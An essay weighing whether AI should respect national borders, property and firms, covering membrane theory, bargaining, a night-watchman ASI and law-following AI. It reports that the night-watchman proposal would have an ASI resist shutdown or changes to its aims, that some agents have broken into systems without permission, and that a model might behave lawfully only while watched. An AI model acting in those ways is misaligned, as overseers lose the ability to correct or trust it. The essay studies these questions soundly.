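# Should an AI respect the boundaries of nations, property and firms?

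## Nations, property and firms as boundaries for an AI

Some AI safety researchers propose to make a powerful AI safe by having it respect boundaries. In its simplest form, the rule is that the AI leaves alone whatever lies inside another being's boundary unless that being agrees. The rule is easy to accept for the human body, where it means that the AI does not injure, drug or operate on people without their consent. But the same researchers list national borders and garden fences as boundaries alongside the skin, and they extend the idea to companies. These additions make the proposal political, because borders and property titles came about through war, purchase, inheritance and legislation, and people still dispute many of them.

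### What boundary proponents mean by a membrane

The idea owes most to one AI safety researcher. Andrew Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, an essay about norms that civilizations with no contact might still share, defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a space. Causal separation means that events on one side have little effect on the other, except through certain openings. The space may be physical, or it may be abstract in the way that a computer network is. Critch gives six examples:

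- the membrane of a cell
- a person's skin
- the fence around a family's yard
- the firewall around a local computer network
- a lasting separation between two social groups
- a national border, with other states or international waters beyond it

Critch takes respecting a boundary to mean making one's approach depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. He suggests that many people find the norm of copying each season's fashions shallower than the norm of asking before entering somebody's home because the fashion norm mostly does not involve a boundary. He defers the argument for this. Firms are not on the list of six, but another of his examples is that Company A should not have free access to Company B's bank accounts.

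A boundary, as the term is used here, is a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings and controls what passes. Many people take the word to mean a rule that somebody has laid down. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, a reference page on the idea, repeats Critch's warning that it does not mean an arbitrary constraint or a social norm, and prefers "membrane" for that reason.

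Although the notion of a boundary was made for organisms, its definition never mentions cells or bodies, so it can also cover states. A national border roughly fits the definition, since passport and customs officers let some people and goods through and stop others, and much of what happens in a country depends on things inside it. This breadth was deliberate. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a survey of writing on the subject, quotes Critch's hope that some principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to carry over to other species and other "scales of organization". An AI might then learn them without first learning everything that humans care about. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as "davidad", gives much the same motive in a comment that the survey reproduces, where he says that protecting boundaries is a far less ambitious and less idiosyncratic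 target than "human values". Critch also argues that a secure boundary helps in bargaining, because it gives each party something to fall back on if talks fail.

The extension has an obvious weakness. A border across open farmland may consist of a line on a map and people's willingness to respect it, whereas a cell membrane works whether or not anyone believes in it. Such a border looks much like a social norm, which is what boundaries were supposed to be distinct from.

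### Sovereignty, jurisdiction, property and legal persons

Lawyers have their own vocabulary for these lines, and four terms from it matter most here.

Sovereignty is supreme authority within a territory and independence from outside authority. Because France is sovereign, German police may not make an arrest in Strasbourg unless France agrees.

Jurisdiction is the legal power to make rules, judge cases and enforce decisions over given people, places or acts. An Ohio court can ordinarily hear a case about a car crash in Cleveland, but not one about a crash in Osaka between two Japanese drivers. Jurisdiction often follows territory, but a state may also tax or punish its own citizens for things they do abroad.

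Property is a set of legal rights over a thing, usually including the rights to use it, keep others away from it and sell it. For example, the owner of an orchard may pick the apples, lock the gate and sell the land.

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, including a company or a state. If a bakery is a company, the company owns the ovens, and a flour supplier who hasn't been paid sues the company rather than the baker.

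The border of a state, the limits of a jurisdiction or a land holding, and the line between an organization and outsiders can all be called societal boundaries. Each is a legal status that doesn't require a physical barrier.

### How many lines one task meets

Suppose a furniture maker in Canada tells its AI agent to open a warehouse in Poland. The agent finds a suitable plot, but the owner may not want to sell. A neighbor has a right of way across one corner and would keep it after a sale. A buyer from outside the European Economic Area also generally needs a permit from Poland's interior minister, so the state can block the purchase even if the owner agrees to sell.

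Next the agent looks for staff. It logs in to a Polish recruitment platform, whose operator allows searches but forbids bulk copying, and plans to send the applicants' files to a server in Toronto. The applicants gave their details for one purpose and perhaps not for others. European Union law lets personal data leave the union only on certain conditions, regardless of the platform's position.

The best candidate runs a warehouse for a rival firm. She has a duty to keep the rival's client list secret, so the agent has to be careful what it asks her in the interview. Polish labor law governs the contract it offers her. If the company sends a manager from Toronto instead, that manager needs permission to cross the border and work.

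This routine office errand involves about nine boundaries. Critch's list clearly includes the platform's firewall and the Polish border. The right of way is harder to place because it legally permits one person to walk through another's fence, so an agent that treated the fence as the whole boundary would get the law wrong. Only some passwords and a clause in an employment contract protect the rival's client list.

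### Refraining, refusing to assist and policing

Even after settling which boundaries an AI should respect, we still have to decide how much "respect" requires. Suppose the head of the furniture company grows tired of waiting for the permit and considers buying the plot through a Polish front man. An AI that only refrains from crossing boundaries would not make the illegal purchase itself. One that also refuses to assist would not draft the front man's contract, even though a human would do the buying. One that polices boundaries would also stop other people, for example by blocking the payment when it learns that a competitor has used a front man for the plot next door.

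Everyday morality already treats committing a wrong differently from helping someone else commit it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to somebody who later breaks into a house. They write that the first is more to blame, even if both did wrong. They still want Claude to refuse some kinds of help outright, because people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to go along with them. The chance that enough of these people would refuse has served as a check. If AI systems do the work instead, that check disappears unless the AI systems can also refuse.

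The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 does not require Claude to police others. Its absolute prohibitions, or "hard constraints", restrict Claude's own actions and do not set goals for it to promote. Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the constraints do not always require it to prevent one. Askell and Carlsmith concede that this has unattractive results in some cases. For example, Claude should not undermine human oversight even to stop someone else's attack. They accept such results for the sake of predictable behavior.

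A harmless rule can become dangerous when an AI starts to enforce it. An agent can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, and Askell and Carlsmith note that refusal is always compatible with their own list. An AI that enforces prohibitions can't avoid conflicts this way. If two break-ins are under way in different towns, it may be able to stop only one. To catch a burglar, it may have to read private messages or enter a house, which means crossing boundaries in order to protect them. In the comments under the 2023 compilation, a defender of the membrane idea considers some hard cases and wonders whether the theory needs a clause such as "minimize net boundary violations". The same commenter then worries that this comes very close to utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the best total outcome. The worry is fair, because an AI that minimizes unauthorized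 crossings, rather than just avoiding them itself, has a reason to seal every border in the world, both to invading armies and to families fleeing them.

Policing boundaries also requires many more judgments than respecting them. An AI that only respects boundaries has to judge just its own actions, so when two farmers dispute a strip of land, it can keep off the strip. A policing AI has to decide which farmer is trespassing and remove that farmer. If it is wrong, it has used force on the rightful owner. Askell and Carlsmith list reasons for caution in a milder case, in which Claude discovers signs of a huge fraud during a task. Claude often lacks context, cannot always check what it sees, may be the target of a deception designed to provoke a harmful intervention, and can repeat one error across many conversations. These reasons also apply to a disputed field, whose legal history is often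 less clear than a set of accounts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a related worry that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. A company whose AI enforced every property line would be making equally broad decisions about who owns what.

Existing law is also enforced only in part. Landowners put up with children who cut across a field, and governments leave old statutes unenforced. People have arranged their lives around that tolerance. An AI that enforced every legal boundary it could detect would remove the tolerance without any change to the law, and it would need more surveillance and force than any government has had.

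Still, refraining from crossing boundaries does not by itself guarantee safety. Another commenter on the compilation imagines an AI that takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. People die, even though the AI has not crossed anyone's boundary. The defender replies that breaking a promise of support would count as a kind of theft. That may be right, but it helps only where the AI has made a promise.

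Such gaps help to explain why some proponents want more than restraint. In the comment already mentioned, Dalrymple's favored goal for an AI is to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which amounts to policing. Dalrymple's technical proposals are more modest. They keep the most capable systems in a box and use only plans that verifiably meet safety criteria, including not violating the natural boundaries of humans. Even defending boundaries would not protect people from everything. According to one explanation quoted in the compilation, the approach could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary.

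Dalrymple wrote about sentient beings, and a state is not one. The drastic version of the proposal applies Dalrymple's verb "defend" to the things on Critch's list. An AI would then defend every existing border and property holding, including those that the people living with them are trying to change.

### Why the question is practical in late 2026

By late 2026, AI agents work for long stretches with little supervision and pass through the systems of many organizations, which gives them more chances to trespass than a chatbot that only answers questions. Some have broken into systems they had no permission to enter. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, explains that the company revised its public rules for its models partly because they now "take more consequential actions in the world". Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the changes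 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under one new note, models may not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not enter a rival's server may not send another agent to do it. Models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when the task looks like a test. However, users can now override the rule about controlling side effects. Mowshowitz regrets that change, though it may alter little in practice. It matters for boundaries because side effects often fall on outsiders, who have no part in the user's instructions.

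How far an AI should respect the boundaries of nations, property and firms depends on why those boundaries deserve respect, and there are three main views. Boundary proponents hold that these boundaries are the membranes of larger living systems and deserve respect for much the same reasons as a body does. Supporters of legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods, would have an AI respect the boundaries already set in law. Many political philosophers take a more demanding view, that a boundary deserves respect only if someone can justify it, especially to the people it excludes.

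## The case for treating societal boundaries as membranes

Critch's 2022 post *«Boundaries», Part 1* uses bargaining theory to argue that homes and borders are among the boundaries worth respecting. Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about how people split a gain they can get only by agreeing. Repeated dealings usually have a huge number of stable outcomes, so theorists need an extra assumption to pick one. The standard solutions assume a fixed fallback point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Critch points out that this point often changes while the parties talk. For example, someone who is threatened during a business negotiation may go to the police instead of going home, and then the failed talks leave the other side far worse off than usual.

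A fallback stays fixed only if each party has a protected place to walk away to. For many people that place is their home, and for a state it is the territory inside its border. Critch describes wars as almost entirely about boundaries, since one side crosses a border or threatens to, and the outcome determines the new borders.

### Dividing a river

Suppose states A and B share a river, and a joint irrigation scheme would bring benefits worth 10, which they can split however they like. Without an agreement each relies on its own wells, which are worth 2. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the split that makes this product as large as possible:

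(A's share − A's fallback) × (B's share − B's fallback)

When the states can divide the total freely, each gets its fallback plus half of the extra value that agreement creates. In other words:

A's share = (total + A's fallback − B's fallback) ÷ 2

B's share follows the same formula with the letters swapped. Here both states get 5.

Now suppose A lies upstream and can credibly threaten to open a dam and flood B's farmland. The flood would leave B at −4, and it would leave A at 1 because A would lose stored water. A's share rises to (10 + 1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7.5 and B's falls to 2.5, although no flood happens. Only the difference between the fallbacks affects the split, so a threat increases a state's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other state more.

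If B can do equal damage in return, say by shelling the dam, the threats cancel out and the split goes back to 5 and 5. But both fallbacks are now −5, so the two states would together lose 20, instead of 6, if talks broke down.

| Situation | Fallbacks (A, B) | Shares (A, B) | Joint loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides respect the border | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 6 |
| A can threaten a flood | 1, −4 | 7.5, 2.5 | 13 |
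| Each can threaten the other | −5, −5 | 5, 5 | 20 |

These sums assume transferable utility, meaning that the states can shift value between them one for one, for instance by paying money. Readers of Critch's essay disagreed about when that assumption holds. One thought it holds as long as the stakes are small enough that each extra dollar is worth about the same. Another replied that the stakes are larger than that in the games that matter most. A whole country's drinking water may well be such a case. Where the assumption does hold, the result doesn't depend on Nash's formula. Kalai and Kalai (2011) show in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that for two parties with complete information, all the major solutions that allow for threats coincide.

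B has reason to doubt the threat, because A would be better off leaving the dam shut if talks failed. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, as neighboring states do.

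B also has a remedy that needs no border. According to the essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a fallback is suspect if the other side chose it only because it expects its opponent to give in. A would never open the dam for its own sake, so B could bargain as if the fallbacks were still 2 and 2. That works if B can hold out and A knows it. A small country whose farms lie below the dam may find it hard to hold out, and with a protected border it wouldn't have to.

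However, a border does not settle every question about a river. Flooding B's fields clearly crosses the border, but A could also keep the water by damming the river on its own land, and B's wells might run dry. If that counts as A staying within its border, the fallbacks might be 6 and 0, and A gets 8. Somebody has to decide whether damming the river crosses the border, and the split depends on that decision.

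Critch suggests three possible sources of protected fallbacks. The parties may have strong physical membranes, or a social convention may protect weaker ones. If neither is true, the parties might have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing which side they would be on. Only the first source depends on the strength of the membrane. In the other two cases, any boundary works if both sides know where it is and expect each other to respect it. The bargaining argument is therefore a good reason to want stable borders, but it only weakly supports the idea that borders resemble biological membranes such as skin.

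In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch gives a further reason, labelled as speculation, which is that living systems that share a space tend to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries. His reasoning is that cause and effect look the same to everyone, while tastes differ, so a rule based on cause and effect is easier to agree on. He suspects that there is a theorem here but does not prove one.

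### Persons first, nations perhaps

Dalrymple wants something narrower. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he accepts a summary of his view in which the important boundaries are those of humans, to some degree those of plants and animals, and "maybe" those of nations and institutions. His ultimate goal is to express mathematically the moral rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

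If persons come first, a border matters mainly for what it does for the people behind it. This makes the view easier to defend, since nobody has to show that a country is alive. But it also leaves more out, and would give States A and B little help with a polluted river. Dalrymple agrees that designers would need to specify some goods separately, such as clean air and clean water, because they don't obviously lie inside anyone's boundary.

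Dalrymple also worries that an AI might protect boundaries too zealously. An AI that guarded people's skin without any rule for consent would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumor, even if the patient had agreed to the operation. Critch's fuller theory would supply such rules, which Dalrymple calls boundary protocols. He considers that theory strictly better than his own if it works, but doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. States need such rules too, because an AI that guarded a border without them would turn back foreign rescue teams that the government had invited in after an earthquake.

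### A superintelligent night watchman

The alignment researcher Eric Neyman has made a proposal centered on states. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), he suggests that a leading power or a coalition build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI of superhuman ability, with the narrow job of keeping world peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state of political theory, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman assumes researchers have already learned how to build AI systems they can trust.

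The night watchman would stop others from crossing boundaries, as well as respecting them itself. It would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave single murders to national authorities. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. To keep its position, it would block or audit rival superintelligences and resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims outside an agreed procedure. Neyman would also have it stop premature claims to space and arrangements that might become permanent, such as AI-enforced authoritarianism.

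The watchman would also prevent underhanded tactics in peacetime talks. In Neyman's example, the United States may not get Muslim countries to sign a deal by threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad. In the river case, the watchman would rule out the flood, and the fallbacks would stay at 2 and 2. But as one reader objected, most negotiation tactics use some kind of leverage. If A refuses to buy B's grain until B makes concessions on water, it is hard to say whether the watchman should step in.

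Changing the watchman's duties, or retiring it, would take a consensus of the world's major powers. Neyman would not name the United States or China in the rules, because they may not be important in a hundred years. For unclear cases, Neyman considers relying on a panel of humans or AIs, a simulated panel, or whatever a fair bargain between the powers would produce "in proportion to how much power they have".

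However, states would settle these terms before the watchman exists, while they can still go to war, and Neyman expects compromises at that stage. China might insist on an exception for an invasion of Taiwan, which Neyman would find sad but perhaps necessary. In the river example, A could use its threat to get the 7.5 to 2.5 split written into the founding treaty, and the watchman would then protect it. Smaller states would also have no vote on later amendments. Better AI would not fix this, because the problem is who writes the rules.

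Another reader asked what would replace war as the last resort, since every later negotiation would depend on the answer. That reader thought present property rights without war might be a reasonable fallback on Earth. That fallback would be clear, but it would also fix each party's position at whatever it held on the day the watchman started work.

### Autonomy and efficiency

In March 2026, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a different reason for protecting groups, which is to preserve their autonomy. By autonomy he means roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others turn hostile, and he applies the idea to families, communities and nations as well as to individuals. Independence is harder for economists to price than the gains from a trade deal, so it tends to be left out of the calculation. Ngo's example is American manufacturing, much of which moved abroad under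 free trade, until even military supply chains depended on Chinese production. A country that cannot manage without a rival's factories has a poor fallback if negotiations with that rival fail.

He finds the same pattern in taxation. A religious community that grows its own food and hardly uses money could lower its income tax by becoming more self-sufficient, because the tax applies only to money that comes in. A tax on the value of its land would come due every year regardless of its income, forcing the community to earn money. Many economists favor land taxes as efficient because nobody can respond by producing less land, but such a tax may make this community give up the way of life it bought the land for.

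Ngo also thinks that territory is hard to price, because a country that gives up land to a neighbor makes its promise to defend the rest less believable. A reader offered France's sale of Louisiana and Russia's sale of Alaska as counterexamples. Ngo replied that distant possessions differ from a homeland, but he had no clear example of a country selling part of its homeland to a neighbor. Another reader noted that tariffs restrict individual liberty. This objection is harder to answer for anyone who wants an AI to respect autonomy at every scale, because a nation often gains independence by limiting what its own citizens may do.

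### Whether a society has a membrane

A society could need a protected fallback, or autonomy, without having a membrane in Critch's technical sense. Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its inside from everything else. Some parts of the boundary carry influence inward, others carry it outward, and the system makes decisions that keep this arrangement going. He speaks of living systems rather than agents partly so that a country still counts when its government is divided.

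Two quantities measure how well the separation holds. Infiltration is influence that gets in without passing through the boundary, and exfiltration is influence that gets out in the same way. Let V be the state of the inside, E the state of the environment, P the incoming part of the boundary and A the outgoing part. Then:

Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

I is mutual information, the amount that learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given". Infiltration is therefore how much better an observer who has already seen everything inside and at the boundary could predict the system's next state by also looking outside. Agg combines the results over time, for instance by averaging. The formula for exfiltration is the same, but with inside and outside swapped. If both are zero, the separation is perfect.

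For a state, ports, customs posts and embassies belong to the incoming part of the membrane, while armies and exporters belong to the outgoing part. Trade and migration are not in themselves leaks, because a container that customs officers inspect and admit, or an immigrant with a visa, enters under the state's own rules. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other because each follows its own decision rule. Smuggled goods and drifting smoke are better candidates for leaks.

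But much of what affects a modern country doesn't pass through customs. Suppose a foreign central bank will raise or lower its interest rate tonight, with even odds, and the home bank always follows the next morning. Today, no domestic information would help predict what the home bank will do, while knowing the foreign decision would be enough to predict it with certainty. If one step of time lasts a day, infiltration is one bit. If a step lasts a second, the news reaches a cable before it reaches the bankers, so it enters through the boundary and infiltration is zero. Critch mentions that one could add a setting for the length of a time step but doesn't think it crucial, though for a state it can determine whether there is any infiltration to measure.

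Low leakage would not guarantee Ngo's kind of autonomy either. A country that imported all its grain through one well-guarded port could still starve if a hostile navy closed it.

A firm meets the decision-making criterion better than the separation criterion. Its managers work constantly to keep it going, but its staff go home every evening, also belong to families and states, and may take their knowledge of its clients to a competitor.

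An empty plot of land is the opposite case. Influences take time to travel, so a thick enough shell of soil and air around any field will briefly screen the middle from the outside. A patch of open ocean would pass the same test. But the plot fails the last part of the definition, because nothing inside it makes decisions to maintain its boundary. The owner does that, perhaps from another city. By Critch's own test, the boundary of a vacant plot therefore encloses no living system, although vacant land is ordinary property. The fenced yard on his list qualifies more easily because a family lives there.

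Critch offers no measurements for any real society. His definition of a membrane uses an older statistical concept, the Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that screens one part of a model from the rest. He calls a membrane an approximate Markov blanket with separate channels in and out. The neuroscientist Karl Friston describes living things in similar terms, and Critch notes that a 2022 book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describes communities as having boundaries too.

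Some philosophers object that a Markov blanket is a feature of a model, and that writers in Friston's tradition mistake it for a real boundary. One of Critch's readers adds that two social groups may have a blanket between them just because they happen not to talk, without anyone keeping them apart. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) denies that organisms have stable blankets, since they continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. If that is right, the comparison with organisms is a poor argument for an AI to keep every border where it is. States can also survive changes to their boundaries, as Poland did when the Allies moved its borders west in 1945.

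### Lines that custom and law choose

Sometimes several boundaries are possible and people have to choose one. A reader of the Dalrymple dialogue gives property rights and the sovereignty of towns as examples, because both vary widely with culture, local law and custom. A walker may cross many private fields in Scotland but would be trespassing in Texas, even if the fields were physically identical.

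The same reader sees an advantage in admitting this, because developers could then build AI systems to respect the boundaries that law already protects, without waiting for a theory that finds the right ones. That seems workable, and the bargaining argument still holds, because a fallback needs only a line that both sides recognize. But the AI would have to know Scottish law to tell whether the walker is trespassing, which removes much of the appeal of membranes. Proponents hoped an AI could recognize them without first learning human customs.

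## The case for following the boundaries that law already draws

If an AI must know Scottish law to tell a walker from a trespasser, its designers might as well have it follow that law. A 2003 act of the Scottish Parliament opens most land to anyone who crosses it responsibly, but lets householders keep enough ground around the house for privacy. The act doesn't say how much ground is enough. In 2007 a court in Perth decided how much was enough for Kinfauns Castle, whose owner had fenced off part of the grounds, and walkers and landowners elsewhere could then read the court's reasons.

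This example illustrates most of the case for taking societal boundaries from law. Elected legislators publicly weighed the walkers' interests against the landowners', and they can amend the act if they got the balance wrong. People on both sides know the rule and have planned around it, for example by putting gates in their fences. Where the act's wording doesn't settle a dispute, a court that neither side controls decides it.

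A developer that writes its own list of boundaries would be suspected of building its politics into the list. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) recalls that many people suspected Google of doing this with Gemini in early 2024, when it drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. More would be at stake if a company decided for itself who owns which field. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law, though imperfect, has more legitimacy in a republic than any other single source of values. Morality also has no agreed list of sources, whereas law comes from a small recognized set, such as constitutions, statutes and court decisions, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

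### Legal alignment and the choice of law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on legal alignment and divides it into three pathways. In one, the AI follows the content of legal rules, doing what the law would require of a human in its place, whether or not the law formally applies to software. For example, an agent building a website checks the license on a photograph before copying it.

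Another approach is for an AI to use lawyers' methods of interpretation. Suppose a developer tells a system to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to reveal who runs an anonymous account. The system would look at similar past cases and at what the instruction was meant to achieve.

The remaining pathway uses legal relationships as models for how an AI should behave. For example, an assistant with access to its user's bank account would stay within the authority the user gave it, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when its instructions were unclear, as the law of agency expects of a human agent.

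Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", meaning that it is necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. The law may allow an investor to buy every house in a village and leave them empty, and an AI with no standard beyond the law would have no reason to object. A lower bound also leaves the AI free to turn down lawful requests. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human values AI should follow, explicitly says this about its own version of the idea.

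Before an AI can follow the law, it needs to know whose law to follow. Kolt and colleagues suggest the answer could depend on where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, or where the people it affects are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

The choice of law matters a great deal to the Canadian furniture maker whose agent is trying to buy a plot in Poland. The law of Ontario, where the user lives, doesn't require a Polish permit, and neither does the law of California, where the agent's developer is based. Irish law, if the agent's servers were there, would add the European Union's data rules but not the permit. Only Polish law, which governs the place where the land lies, includes both the permit and the neighbor's right of way.

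Courts already have rules for choosing which jurisdiction's law applies, known as conflict of laws. For title to land, they almost always apply the law of the place where the land is. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems should use these principles too. The principles work well for land because its location is fixed, but less well for a database with copies on three continents.

### Law-following agents and henchmen

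O'Keefe and colleagues make the most developed proposal of this kind. Their law-following AI is loyal to its user but refuses to obey illegal orders or to pursue lawful ends by illegal means. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that would serve its user and it expects to get away with it. A henchman may obey most laws most of the time, since fines and lawsuits hurt its user, but unlike a law-following AI it has no reason to obey when it expects no penalty and its user would benefit.

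The proposal would give AI agents legal duties but no rights. It does not cover every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about constitutional law, basic tort law and core criminal law, and are unsure about the rest. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits after the fact.

The choice of laws an AI must follow affects which boundaries it respects. A list of central crimes would include burglary and breaking into computers, but it may leave out zoning rules and websites' terms of use. A minimal law-following AI might therefore respect the boundary of a house more firmly than a customs border.

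When the law is unclear, the agent could predict how a court would rule. If two farmers dispute a strip of land, it would read the deeds and earlier cases and estimate who would win. O'Keefe and colleagues would bar it from counting on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since those might change the outcome without making the act legal. They also worry that a single judge's ruling could change how every law-following agent behaves at once, and suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges hear such cases. Prediction helps less with questions that never reach a court, including many about what one state may do to another.

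Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that it is easier to align an AI with law than with values. An agent that follows the letter of the law will look for the permitted strategy closest to the forbidden one. Suppose a country bars foreigners from buying farmland but its statute doesn't mention leases, and an agent acting for a foreign buyer offers to lease a farm for 999 years. To see that this defeats the rule's purpose, the agent has to work out what that purpose is. Hernandez Delgado argues that this requires moral and social reasoning, which brings back the disputes that law was supposed to avoid.

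A reader of statutes might think this is only partly right. That reply has some force, because working out what legislators were trying to do is a narrower task than deciding what they should have wanted, and debates and court decisions provide evidence of their aims.

Hernandez Delgado also objects that a capable model may behave lawfully in tests and differently once oversight weakens. This objection is harder to answer, but it applies equally to an AI trained to respect membranes, so it gives no reason to prefer membranes.

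Developers have only partly adopted the idea that an AI should follow the law. Kolt and colleagues report that published rules for some models require compliance with applicable law. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that obeying the law is not among the hard constraints in Claude's constitution.

### Agents that keep treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the proposal to relations between states. A treaty-following agent follows its government's instructions unless they would break a designated treaty. The article focuses on agents that states deploy and on new treaties written for AI. Such a treaty might forbid agents to break into important national networks, attack critical infrastructure, support coups or otherwise interfere severely with a government's sovereignty.

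The main attraction of law-following AI is that it could make states' promises more believable. As *Law-Following AI 3* observes, a state or company acts only through its agents, so others will hesitate to make a deal with it unless it can show that those agents will comply. Inspectors could watch what each government tells its AI systems to do, but that might expose military secrets. The parties would need less inspection if they could verify that the agents were built to refuse forbidden orders, though nobody has yet shown how to verify this reliably.

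In the example of the two states that share a river, suppose an AI agent controls A's dam and will not flood B, whatever A's ministers order. A's threat then loses its force, and the states can bargain from their original fallbacks. However, A has to agree to the treaty first, and it may demand something in return. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives B some protection, because it voids a treaty that one side obtained by unlawful force or the threat of it. That would cover a threatened invasion, though lawyers could dispute whether it covers a threatened flood.

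### Unjust and authoritarian law

South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Black South Africans from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country. Parliament passed it, officials published it and courts applied it, but most of the people it dispossessed could not vote. An AI that followed the law would have refused to help a Black farmer buy a white neighbor's field.

Kolt and colleagues answer that a robustly aligned AI would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it. An AI that picked which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law, so they suggest using international human rights as the standard where domestic law violates those rights. The Land Act would fail that standard today. The standard would be less help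 in deciding who should own a particular farm, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects property from arbitrary seizure but has no rule for dividing it.

O'Keefe and colleagues limit their claim instead. They want law to be one constraint on an AI among others, leave room for it to reason morally, and accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. *Position* adds that most lawbreaking is self-interested fraud, theft or bribery rather than civil disobedience. This is a good reason for a general rule against helping lawbreakers, but it does not help the farmer.

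The freedom to turn down lawful requests solves part of the problem. An AI could decline to draft eviction notices under the Land Act without breaking any law, since the law seldom orders a bystander to help, but it could not lawfully arrange the farmer's purchase. A law-following AI can refuse to help enforce an unjust boundary, but it can't help anyone cross one unless it has an exception for unjust laws. If it also policed the boundary, it would do much more harm. Kolt warns that AI agents able to detect and punish every infraction could end civil disobedience, and might punish people before they could challenge a law in court.

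Authoritarian states raise a further difficulty, because the argument from democratic legitimacy gives an AI no reason to obey a dictator's decrees or respect a dictatorship's borders. International law protects those borders because its rules on territory are meant to keep states from attacking and dominating one another, so they apply to every state, however it chooses its government.

### What states owe each other

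Existing legal boundaries are the main precedent for restraint between unequal powers. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter (1945) forbids states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) bars the United Nations itself from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through Security Council enforcement measures.

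The wider duty of states not to intervene in each other's affairs comes mainly from customary law, the general practice that states accept as legally binding. The General Assembly set out this duty in the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970. Under the declaration, no state may intervene in another's internal or external affairs for any reason, or use economic or political measures to coerce another into giving up its sovereign rights. It also bars states from recognizing territory taken by force as lawfully acquired.

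The International Court of Justice set out the best-known test for unlawful intervention in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. Under it, an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion and concerns a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.

The court held that the United States had intervened unlawfully by training, arming and financing the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua also complained that the United States had stopped its economic aid, cut imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and then imposed a trade embargo. The court did not regard these measures as a breach of the non-intervention rule, but it found that the embargo violated a commercial treaty between the two countries.

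Neyman's night watchman left open whether state A may refuse to buy B's grain until B makes concessions on water. The court's finding suggests that A is probably within its rights unless it has promised to trade. That is in tension with the 1970 declaration, which names economic coercion, and the court gave almost no reasons for its finding. The line between pressure and coercion is still unclear, and states disagree about how the rule applies to hacking and data.

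Three exceptions allow one state to use force on another's territory:

- **Consent.** France sent troops to Mali in 2013 at the request of Mali's government, though it can be unclear who may speak for a state.
- **Self-defense.** A state may respond to an armed attack, alone or with allies, as far as is necessary and proportionate.
- **Security Council authorization.** In 1990 the council authorized states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

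Some governments claim a further right to stop atrocities without the council's approval, but most states have not accepted it.

The case also shows how hard the rule is to enforce against a great power. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

### Whether the rule has kept borders in place

Conquest has become much rarer since 1945. The political scientist Mark Zacher found in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that about 80% of wars over territory between 1648 and 1945 led to a transfer of land, compared with 30% between 1946 and 2000.

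The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro report a similar change in *The Internationalists* (2017). Between 1816 and 1928 there was about one conquest every ten months, and after 1948 about one every four years. Because there are now many more states, the risk to each has fallen even further, from about 1.3% a year to under 0.2%. The average area taken each year fell from roughly 114,000 square miles to 6,000.

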